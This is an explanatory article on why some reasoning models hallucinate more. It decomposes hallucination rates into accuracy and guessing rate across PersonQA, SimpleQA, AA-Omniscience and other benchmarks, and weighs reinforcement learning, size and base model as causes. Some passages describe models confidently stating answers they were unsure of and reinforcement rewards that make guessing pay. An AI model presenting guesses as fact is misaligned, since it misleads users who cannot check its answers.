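# Why Some Reasoning Models Hallucinate More: Reinforcement Learning, Distillation, Model Size and Pretraining Knowledge

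## What was observed, and what would show its cause?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, such as an invented birthplace, a nonexistent court ruling or a date wrong by a decade. All language models hallucinate to some extent. How often a model does so depends partly on how much it has learned and on whether it abstains when it has learned nothing useful. To abstain is to decline to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

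A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in 2024, and reasoning models soon overtook older models in mathematics, programming and science. In April 2025, OpenAI published results for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions about people, o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often. These results are surprising because a model that reasons at length can review a draft answer and remove doubtful claims.

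Proposed causes include reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training behind these models), training on a different model's written reasoning, smaller size, and a different starting model. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in more than one of these ways, so the published figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### How developers make a reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The adjustments make the model better at predicting each next word in a very large body of text. The weights come to encode facts, without anyone entering them directly, because facts help the model predict words. For example, a model can more easily complete a sentence about Marie Curie's birthplace if its weights encode that she was born in Warsaw. Researchers call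 such facts parametric knowledge, to distinguish them from facts that a model looks up in a document or on the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

Next, the developer trains the base model to reproduce example answers to questions and requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This is often followed by preference training, which uses people's comparisons of answers to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. The result is an instruct model, the ordinary kind of chatbot.

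Reasoning training follows the earlier training stages, or sometimes comes directly after pretraining. One of the two main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes out its reasoning (a reasoning trace) and then a final answer. The program marks the answer, and training makes traces that ended in a correct answer more probable. If the program gives credit for correct answers and nothing for an honest "I don't know", guessing never scores worse than abstaining, which is why this stage is suspected of increasing hallucination.

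In distillation, the developer collects traces from an existing reasoning model, the teacher, and fine-tunes a student model to reproduce them, without trial and error. This is also SFT, but on long traces instead of short answers. Developers train some reasoning models with only reinforcement learning (RL-only models), some with only fine-tuning on traces (SFT-only), and some with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (SFT+RL).

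### The figures of April 2025

OpenAI (2025) reported results on two tests of factual recall in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the document describing how it tested the models. PersonQA is OpenAI's own set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. SimpleQA has about four thousand short-answer questions on varied subjects.

On PersonQA, o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%, while o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. The results for o1 and o3 differed much less on SimpleQA, where o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 44%, and o3 answered 49% correctly and hallucinated on 51%. On the same test, o4-mini answered 20% correctly and hallucinated on 79%.

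OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly on PersonQA, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate claims as well as more false ones. It added that finding the cause would take more research.

Other things equal, a model that makes more claims will make more false ones, but the remark about o3 does not explain why it makes more claims than o1. Within days, Neil Chowdhury, a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce who had previously worked at OpenAI, suggested to the news site TechCrunch that the kind of reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces but does not remove.

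OpenAI trained the whole o-series, including o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the use of reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the difference between o1 and o3 in this table. If reinforcement learning made o3 worse, as that hypothesis proposes, the reason must be how much of it OpenAI used, or which problems and rewards it used.

### Separating what a model knows from how readily it answers

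A question in a test of this sort can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Write A for the share of all questions that the model answers correctly (its accuracy), W for the share it answers wrongly, and D for the share on which it abstains. Then

A + W + D = 1.

The guessing rate, g, is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model does not get right:

g = W / (1 − A).

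Rearranging gives W = g × (1 − A). The share of wrong answers can therefore grow because the model gets fewer questions right, which increases 1 − A, or because it abstains less often on the rest, which increases g. A hallucination score alone combines both effects.

| Test | Model | Correct (A) | Wrong (W) | Abstained (D) | Guessing rate (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
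| PersonQA | o3 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

OpenAI published the columns for A and W. The other two are calculated from these, assuming that every response was correct, wrong or an abstention, and that both published figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about the second assumption, because it describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But if the figures were shares of attempted answers only, A and W would add up to 1, and for o1 on PersonQA they add up to 0.63. Some responses may also have been partly right, and the calculation would wrongly count these as abstentions.

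With that proviso, when o1 did not have the right answer on PersonQA, it guessed and gave a wrong one about three times in ten, while o3 did so about eight times in ten. If o3 had guessed at o1's rate, with its own higher accuracy, it would have hallucinated on about 12% of the questions, fewer than o1's 16%. The higher guessing rate therefore accounts for the whole increase from o1's 16% to o3's 33%. o3 and o4-mini guessed at similar rates, and the gap between their hallucination rates comes from accuracy.

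The simplest reading is that o3 knew more than o1 and still hallucinated more, though this may slightly overstate o3's knowledge. From o1 to o3, abstentions fell by 29 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17. About three in four of o1's answers were right, compared with only about two in five of the net additional answers from o3. This is roughly what we would expect if the two models had similar knowledge but o3 was more willing to answer when unsure, so that it gave guesses o1 would have withheld, some of them correct. On either reading, it is hard to argue from these numbers that o3 hallucinated more because it knew less.

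The SimpleQA results also look different after the division. OpenAI called the effect on that test minor, and the hallucination rate was only modestly higher, at 51% for o3 against 44% for o1. But o1 already answered nearly every question, with a guessing rate of 0.83, which left little room for an increase. On these figures, o3 abstained on almost no questions.

The guessing rate g has two limitations. First, a wrong answer is not always a guess in the ordinary sense, because a model may have learned a false belief from its training text and have no internal sign that it is wrong. Second, as accuracy rises, the questions left over are harder, so g covers somewhat different questions for two models with different accuracy.

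Accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. A model that answers 47% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest has the same accuracy as one that answers 47% correctly and makes up answers to the rest. Accuracy also rises when a model guesses more, because some guesses are correct. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen o3 as a clear improvement on o1.

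### What the other benchmarks measure

TriviaQA, which Mandar Joshi and colleagues published in 2017, consists of quiz questions written by trivia enthusiasts, paired with documents that contain the answers. Researchers now often ask the questions without the documents to test a model's parametric knowledge. The usual score is accuracy, so TriviaQA results don't show whether a model has started guessing more or less often unless the experimenter counts abstentions separately.

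Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built their test, *AA-Omniscience*, around that gap. An automated agent used authoritative sources to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities, and filtered them for difficulty and ambiguity. The model being tested gets no documents or tools. Its prompt includes instructions to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

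Jackson and colleagues define "hallucination rate" differently from OpenAI. They divide the number of incorrect answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct, which is the guessing rate with partial answers included in the denominator. OpenAI divides incorrect answers by all questions. On PersonQA, o3's rate was about 80% by the first definition and 33% by the second. Comparing a 2025 figure from OpenAI with a 2026 figure from Artificial Analysis without converting one of them therefore gives a false picture of how rates changed. The Artificial Analysis benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that answered nothing would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

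The first results show that a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess are only loosely related. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort shared the best accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Haiku to about 22%.

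Performance on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) depends very little on what a model knows. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, as judged by another language model. The judge's verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

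No stored fact would help a model with the question about the dog, so a low score on such questions suggests a readiness to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. But noticing that a question is defective is a different skill from noticing that one has forgotten, or never learned, where somebody was born. A model might be good at one and poor at the other, so a result on AbstentionBench may not carry over to PersonQA.

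### Did the rise last?

Guessing rates among OpenAI's models stayed high well after o3 and then dropped. GPT-5's 81% dates from late 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 92% on AA-Omniscience for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Accuracy rose by four points at the same time, so the improvement did not come from withholding correct answers.

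Anthropic's models moved the other way over the same months, by smaller steps. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2%, then the highest on record, for its successor, Fable 5.1. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Correct and wrong answers both grew as shares of all questions, as they did from o1 to o3, but by only about two points each, so the net score stayed level.

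Anthropic reports the same pattern in another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the system card, on factual questions without access to sources, the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose to 50%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic writes that it found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure about, which suggests that some of these wrong answers are guesses rather than false beliefs.

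Google's models are the strongest evidence that reasoning models need not hallucinate more. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark, dropping questions that had become too easy. The new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1.

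These figures imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong, a guessing rate of about 0.69. For a user who cannot check the answers, that is a large difference between two models from the same season. Argon reaches its 4% while leaving about half of the questions or more without a full answer. Its accuracy must be below 50%, because its net score is outside the top three.

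The rise of April 2025 therefore did not become a steady trend across reasoning models. Rates rise from one version to the next in some families and fall in others, and in late 2026 guessing rates among leading models range from 4% to around 70%. Training a model to reason evidently does not have to produce a high rate. It could still push the rate upward, since Google may have seen such an effect and trained against it.

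### What a causal test has to hold fixed

In the AA-Omniscience results of 2025, Jackson and colleagues found a low hallucination rate for Llama 3.1 405B, an instruct model from Meta, and a high one for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. This contrast is consistent with the theory that reasoning training raises the guessing rate, but it doesn't establish it, because the two models also come from different companies, learned from different text and differ more than threefold in size. Each of these is a confound, meaning another difference between the models that could account for the result.

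A proper test of what causes hallucination changes one factor and keeps at least five others equal.

Models being compared most obviously need the same base model, since pretraining determines which facts they can recall. Size matters because a larger network can store more facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) observes a strong relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience among models with published weights. Training data after pretraining also needs to match, or differ only in the respect under study, because a set of example answers can contain many admissions of ignorance or none, and can introduce new facts.

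The prompt's effect on guessing is easy to overlook. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction to abstain when in doubt, and the same model may guess at a different rate on a test that omits it. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models just by adding a description of the situations that call for it. Finally, models differ in answer-time reasoning, the amount of text they write before committing to an answer. A reasoning model that writes thousands of words and an instruct model that replies at once differ in both their training and their answer-time reasoning.

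OpenAI disclosed almost none of this for o1, o3 and o4-mini. The system card does not name a base model for any of them, so o1 and o3 may or may not share one. It also gives no parameter counts. OpenAI's remarks make it clear that o4-mini is a smaller model, but not how much smaller, and nothing indicates how o1 and o3 compare in size. The system card describes the training data only in broad categories: public internet text, material from partners, and contributions from users, trainers and researchers.

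OpenAI also says that it filters the data to reduce personal information. If OpenAI changed this filter between models, the change could well affect a test about people more than a general test, but outsiders can't tell whether it was changed. The section on hallucination omits the prompts and the amount of reasoning each model used. It also omits the number of questions in PersonQA, so the margin of error is unknown. The figures for o1 come from the latest version of that model at the time, not the one OpenAI first released.

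Testing Chowdhury's hypothesis on these models would also require knowing how the reinforcement learning for o3 differed from that for o1, but OpenAI describes both in the same general phrases. The table from April 2025 shows that the guessing rate rose, but not why.

Models with published weights allow better comparisons. One approach is to compare a reasoning model with the exact instruct model its developer made it from. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The models in each pair share their pretraining and size, which removes the two largest confounds. They still differ in their reasoning at answer time, so the researchers also varied how many words of reasoning each reasoning model could write.

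Another approach is to test a single model after each stage of its training and measure the change at each step. This is possible with Tülu 3, a family of open models, because its developers published a copy after SFT, then after preference training, then after RLVR. This approach also has a weakness, because each stage changes both the data and the method. A shift after RLVR might come from the mathematics problems rather than the reinforcement learning.

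To separate even those possible causes, an experimenter has to train two copies of one model on the same problems and change only one thing, such as whether abstaining earns any reward. Researchers outside the large companies can afford to do this only with models far smaller than o3, and they then need to argue that the results apply to larger models.

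## Does a smaller model hallucinate more because it knows less?

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result on PersonQA to its size, because smaller models know less. Smaller models do know less, but one that abstained whenever it lacked the answer would hardly hallucinate. There is strong evidence that smaller models are less accurate, but little evidence that small size makes a model guess more.

### Why facts take up parameters

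A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a colleague used invented facts to estimate the limit at about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and John Morris and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) builds on these estimates and uses a range of 2 to 4 bits.

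A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. If a museum could plausibly have been founded in any of about 500 years, finding the right one takes nine yes-or-no choices, each halving the range, so the year is about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, storing it takes the equivalent of four or five parameters, plus whatever links the year to the museum. A model can't save this space by reasoning, because it can't work out the year from the other facts it has stored.

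Procedures differ from facts because one rule covers many cases. The rule for adding fractions takes up the same space however many fractions a model adds, and better training can produce a more compact version of it. Researchers have observed that the capability developers can fit into a model of a given size doubles about every three and a half months, a trend called the Densing Law. Li tested whether the trend holds for facts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require a lot of reasoning, newer models gained about two percentage points a month over older models of the same size. On SimpleQA, they gained 0.03 points a month. On Li's own test of factual knowledge, 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 gained 0.13 points a month, which is a tenth of what the Densing Law predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is how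 a small model like o4-mini can be strong in mathematics and programming and still answer only 36% of questions about people correctly.

A model too small to store everything in its training text loses rare facts first. A few facts, such as the capital of Norway, appear in that text many times, but most appear in only a handful of documents. Researchers call these rare facts the long tail. A model gets another chance to learn a fact each time it appears, so even small models retain common facts, but only large ones retain the tail. The tail is also very long. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a free online database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

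A model's knowledge of a fact depends on how often the text states that fact, which may be rare even when the subject is famous. In Li's data on well-known institutions and places, models got 73% of questions about names right, but only 47% of questions about founding years. Thousands of pages may name a bridge, but few mention when it opened. False answers are also more likely for years because any four-digit number looks plausible. Models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of the questions about years, compared with under 1% of those about capitals.

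### How closely knowledge follows size

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. For example, a third-tier question asks for the year of the Battle of Hastings, a fifth-tier question asks for the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a seventh-tier question asks which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). About a quarter of the questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field plus one paper, system, institution or co-author, because a model could often guess the field. A correct answer earns one point, a correct field without supporting detail earns half a point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Li later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names.

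Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rises by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R-squared = 0.91).

Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks. The parameters used for that piece, called active parameters, are far fewer than the total. Among 41 of these models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Facts therefore seem to be spread across all the subnetworks, including those not used for a given piece of text.

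The way Li chose the questions builds part of the size trend into the test, which makes the fit look better than it should. Li sorted the questions into tiers by putting them to six models of increasing size, and removed about 15% of the candidates because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. But SimpleQA has no such filter, and scores on it follow size almost as closely (R-squared 0.90), although Li could find published scores for only ten suitable models.

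Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, reached a similar result with a different kind of fact. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A verification service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records, and a language model judged whether the reference fitted the topic. The combined score runs from 0 to 1. One of the researchers co-founded the verification service, so the others checked it against human reviewers. In 301 ratings, it never accepted an invented reference as real, though it missed 17 real ones.

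The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters on every word. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Average recall rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R-squared 0.79). Some families scored above the fitted line and others below it, so knowledge depends on more than size.

To predict recall on a single topic, Smith and colleagues fitted a formula with two inputs:

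recall = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation across pairs of model and topic. According to its coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves recall about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many publications.

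Smith and colleagues based the formula on superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in. The representations overlap, so retrieving one fact also picks up interference from others. A larger model has more directions and less interference, and a fact that appears often in training gives a stronger signal. Recall succeeds when the signal exceeds the interference. The data fit this account but don't prove it, because other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

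Of the references Llama 3.1 405B gave, 72% were correct in every detail, and the service could not confirm 13%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. The median correct reference had 806 citations for the large model and 2,419 for the small one, so the small model's correct references were mostly to famous papers. Llama 3.2, at 1 billion parameters, often had nothing to retrieve. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

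Even very large models do poorly on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic.

They asked every model to provide only a list of ten references, without commentary. The models therefore had almost no opportunity to abstain, and they produced 98% of the references requested. The guessing rate here is close to 1 for every model, so when a model doesn't know a real reference, it almost always invents one. The experiment is good evidence about how much the models know, but it can't show whether a small model would guess if the prompt allowed it to say that it didn't know.

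### Does a smaller model guess more readily?

Kirichenko and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 at 70 billion, on AbstentionBench. Averaged over the benchmark's datasets, size had almost no effect on how often the models abstained when they should have. But most of the questions on which a model should abstain have no answer it could have learned, so the result may not hold for facts that a model doesn't know.

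Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate on AA-Omniscience, where the questions do have answers, but did not consistently have lower guessing rates. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, a small model from Nvidia, had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size.

Li also published each model's share of wrong answers in each tier. The table shows each model's average share over the seven tiers and a guessing rate calculated from it. The rates are approximate because some answers earned half a point.

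| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 33% | 64% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 40% | 58% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 47% | 53% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 39% | 6% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 52% | 5% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 4% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 10% | 0.41 |

Google's Gemma 3 models of every size almost always guess when they don't know the answer. The larger ones give fewer wrong answers only because they know more. Meta's Llama 3.1 models rarely guess, and the 8-billion-parameter model does so about as often as the 70-billion-parameter one. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the full model guesses far more often than the smaller models and gives more wrong answers, even though it knows much more.

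Wrong-answer rates differ much more between developers than between model sizes. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6% of the questions wrong, while Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times as large and has more knowledge, answered 53% wrong. Since developers choose how to train their models to handle uncertainty, this pattern suggests that training determines how often a model guesses and that size has little effect.

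Li's scoring experiments support the same conclusion. With no penalty for wrong answers, size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. The figure drops to 83% if each wrong answer loses one point and tier scores can fall below zero, and to 72% with a penalty of two points. Size predicts what a model gets right better than it predicts the balance of right and wrong answers.

### How much of o4-mini's rate comes from missing knowledge?

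The formula W = g × (1 − A) lets us estimate how o4-mini would have done with another model's knowledge or readiness to guess. On PersonQA, o4-mini failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly, and its guessing rate was 0.75. With o3's accuracy, it would have failed on only 41%, for a hallucination rate of 0.41 × 0.75 = 0.31. That is close to o3's actual rate of 0.33, so o4-mini's lesser knowledge accounts for the whole gap between the two models' hallucination rates.

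By contrast, most of the gap between o4-mini and o1 comes from o4-mini guessing more often. If o4-mini had kept its own accuracy but guessed at o1's rate, its hallucination rate would have been 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.19, close to o1's 0.16. The table shows the same calculation for SimpleQA, using the April 2025 figures, and for Li's questions, which give an independent check because Li tested all three models.

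| o4-mini's hallucination rate | PersonQA | SimpleQA | Li's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 48% | 79% | 18% |
| With o3's accuracy | 31% | 50% | 12% |
| With o1's accuracy | 40% | 52% | 14% |
| With o1's guessing rate | 19% | 66% | 9% |
| o3's actual rate | 33% | 51% | 14% |
| o1's actual rate | 16% | 44% | 6% |

On PersonQA, o4-mini's hallucination rate was 32 percentage points higher than o1's. Lesser knowledge accounts for between 3 and 8 of those points, depending slightly on which factor is changed first. Changing o4-mini's accuracy to match o1's first removes 8 points, while changing its guessing rate first leaves 3 points for knowledge to explain. On Li's questions, lesser knowledge accounts for between 2 and 5 of the 12 points.

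On SimpleQA, by contrast, o4-mini's lesser knowledge accounts for 22 to 27 of the 35 points by which its hallucination rate exceeds o1's. The share is this large because o1 already guessed so often on that test. Lack of knowledge raises hallucination rates most in models that seldom abstain.

These estimates treat accuracy as a measure of knowledge, although lucky guesses also raise accuracy. On PersonQA, o4-mini guessed much more than o1, so more of its correct answers were probably luck, and the two models' knowledge probably differs by more than the 11 points between their accuracy scores. If one guess in four was right, o4-mini knew only 20% of the answers and o1 knew 42%, and lesser knowledge accounts for 6 to 13 of the 32 points between their hallucination rates. More frequent guessing still explains most of that gap. The comparison with o3 hardly changes, because o3 and o4-mini guessed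 at similar rates.

OpenAI's results for an earlier small model, o3-mini, are also evidence against size as the main cause. Released in January 2025, o3-mini hallucinated on 14.8% of PersonQA questions, slightly less than o1, although it knows less than o4-mini by Li's measure (53% against 65%). If limited knowledge were enough to produce o4-mini's 48% hallucination rate, o3-mini should have hallucinated at least as often.

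OpenAI has not published the sizes of o3 and o4-mini, but Li's fitted line can be used in reverse to estimate them roughly from the models' factual scores. It puts o3 at about 2.1 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 650 billion to 6.7 trillion, and o4-mini at about 370 billion. Because these estimates are derived from the scores, they can't independently confirm that o4-mini knows less because it is smaller.

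### Two small models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini hallucinates far less than o4-mini, the small reasoning model of the previous generation, without an increase in knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), which mainly argues that common tests reward guessing, compares the two models in a table.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
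| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Guessing rate (calculated) | 0.99 | 0.33 |

The figures for o4-mini differ a little from the 20% and 79% that OpenAI reported in April. The two models got nearly the same share of questions right, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Nearly all of that difference comes from o4-mini guessing more often. A small model's limited knowledge therefore does not necessarily lead to a high hallucination rate.

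The comparison also gives a rough idea of how often guesses succeed on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered an additional 51% of the questions compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which raised its share of correct answers by 2 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 49. If the two models know about the same amount, about one in 25 of those extra answers was right.

The two models may also differ in size, starting model and training data, so the comparison can't establish why gpt-5-thinking-mini is more cautious. Its caution may also lower its score more on other questions. On Li's test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to 3% of the questions, compared with 18% for o4-mini, but it scored 56%, nine points lower than o4-mini. GPT-5 mini may have learned fewer facts than o4-mini, or it may decline to answer some questions that it could answer correctly.

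Li found a similar pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. Sonnet 4 abstained on 85% of the fifth-tier questions, and the older model on 15%. Li thinks much of the difference is probably due to caution rather than lost knowledge, but the test cannot distinguish the two because it gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know."

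## Could a different base model explain the rise?

A model's size limits how many facts it can hold, and its pretraining text determines which ones. A model pretrained mostly on mathematics and code will know different facts from one of the same size pretrained mostly on encyclopedias and news. If OpenAI built o3 or o4-mini on a new base model, part of the change in hallucination could have been present before reasoning training began.

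### Equal size, unequal knowledge

Base models give the cleanest evidence because nobody has yet trained them to abstain or to reason. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several base models on TriviaQA without the supporting documents, after giving them three example questions with answers. MiMo-7B-Base answered 45.4% correctly, Qwen2.5-7B 54.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 63.2%. The Llama model's slightly larger size hardly explains its lead, since the much larger Qwen2.5-32B scored only 64.1%.

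If all three of these small models had a guessing rate of 0.9, then by the formula W = g × (1 − A) they would hallucinate on 49%, 41% and 33% of the questions. Reasoning training would not be the cause of this 16-point spread. At a guessing rate of 0.1, the spread would be under two points.

Smith and colleagues found similar differences between families in their test of scholarly references. Llama models consistently recalled more than the common size trend predicts, while Gemma and Qwen models recalled less. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, ahead of Gemma 3 27B at 0.22 and Qwen3 32B at 0.29. Qwen3 8B, the same size as the Llama model, scored 0.05. It drew on only 62 first-author surnames for 236 references, and "Smith" turned up in all 24 topics. (Both Qwen3 scores are for the models with reasoning switched off.)

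Most of these models had been trained further after pretraining, which may account for some of the difference. For example, Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, scored 0.70, while the original scored 0.64. That gap of 0.06 is much smaller than the 0.27 gap between the two 8-billion-parameter models. Smith and colleagues suggest that data curation or training procedure causes the differences between model families, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to any model's training text.

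### A reasoning model with little factual knowledge for its size

In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models with downloadable weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion and 4 billion are active for each token. OpenAI pretrained them on text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, then applied reinforcement learning similar to o3's. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b solved 96% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, but its factual recall is much weaker.

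| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Guessing rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 78% | 0.94 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 91% | 0.98 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 23% | 75% | 0.98 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 49% | 0.70 |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 53% | 0.63 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 36% | 0.56 |

gpt-oss-120b recalls little even for its size, although OpenAI attributes the poor results to size. Llama 3.3 70B, which has 60% as many parameters, answered 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when Yao and colleagues tested it, though they used a different grader. On scholarly references, Smith and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 0.14, close to that of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Mixtral 8x22B, which is also a mixture of experts and has only slightly more total parameters, scored 0.49.

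A pretraining mix that favors science and code is one plausible reason for gpt-oss-120b's weak factual recall. The model also uses far fewer active parameters than Mixtral (5 billion against 39 billion), and OpenAI stored most of its weights at about four bits each, which could make it lose some facts. OpenAI released only the finished models, so outsiders cannot readily check whether the base model's recall was already this weak.

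Weak recall explains only a small part of the PersonQA result. The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-120b is 13 points higher than o4-mini's. Lower accuracy accounts for 3 or 4 of those points, and the rest comes from more frequent guessing. On SimpleQA, lower accuracy accounts for the whole 3-point gap, because both models guess nearly every time.

The table also shows that the hallucination rate OpenAI reported for o4-mini on PersonQA fell from 48% in April to 36% in August, with the same accuracy. The calculated guessing rate fell from 0.75 to 0.56. OpenAI gives no reason for the change in its section on hallucinations. It may have changed the prompt, grader, reasoning setting or model version. Even the lower figure is more than twice o1's 16%, but a 10-point gap between two models in different OpenAI tables could easily come from how OpenAI ran the test.

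### What outsiders can tell about o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's system card doesn't name the base model for any of these three, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. According to the gpt-oss card, o4-mini has the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads) as GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. This is weak evidence that the two share a base model, because OpenAI also used an extended version of this tokenizer for gpt-oss, which it pretrained separately.

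Accuracy is not a reliable clue either. DeepSeek's (2025) paper on the reasoning model R1 reported SimpleQA accuracy ranging from 17.8% to 30.3% across five versions built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The 12-point gain from o1 to o3 on PersonQA could therefore have come from later training alone.

Li proposes a more promising test, which compares the wrong answers two models give about rare facts. Two separately pretrained models seldom give the same wrong founding year for an obscure museum, for example, but models that share weights do so more often. The test needs no access to the weights, so outsiders could apply it to o1 and o3. But it needs wrong answers from both models, so it works less well on a model that often abstains.

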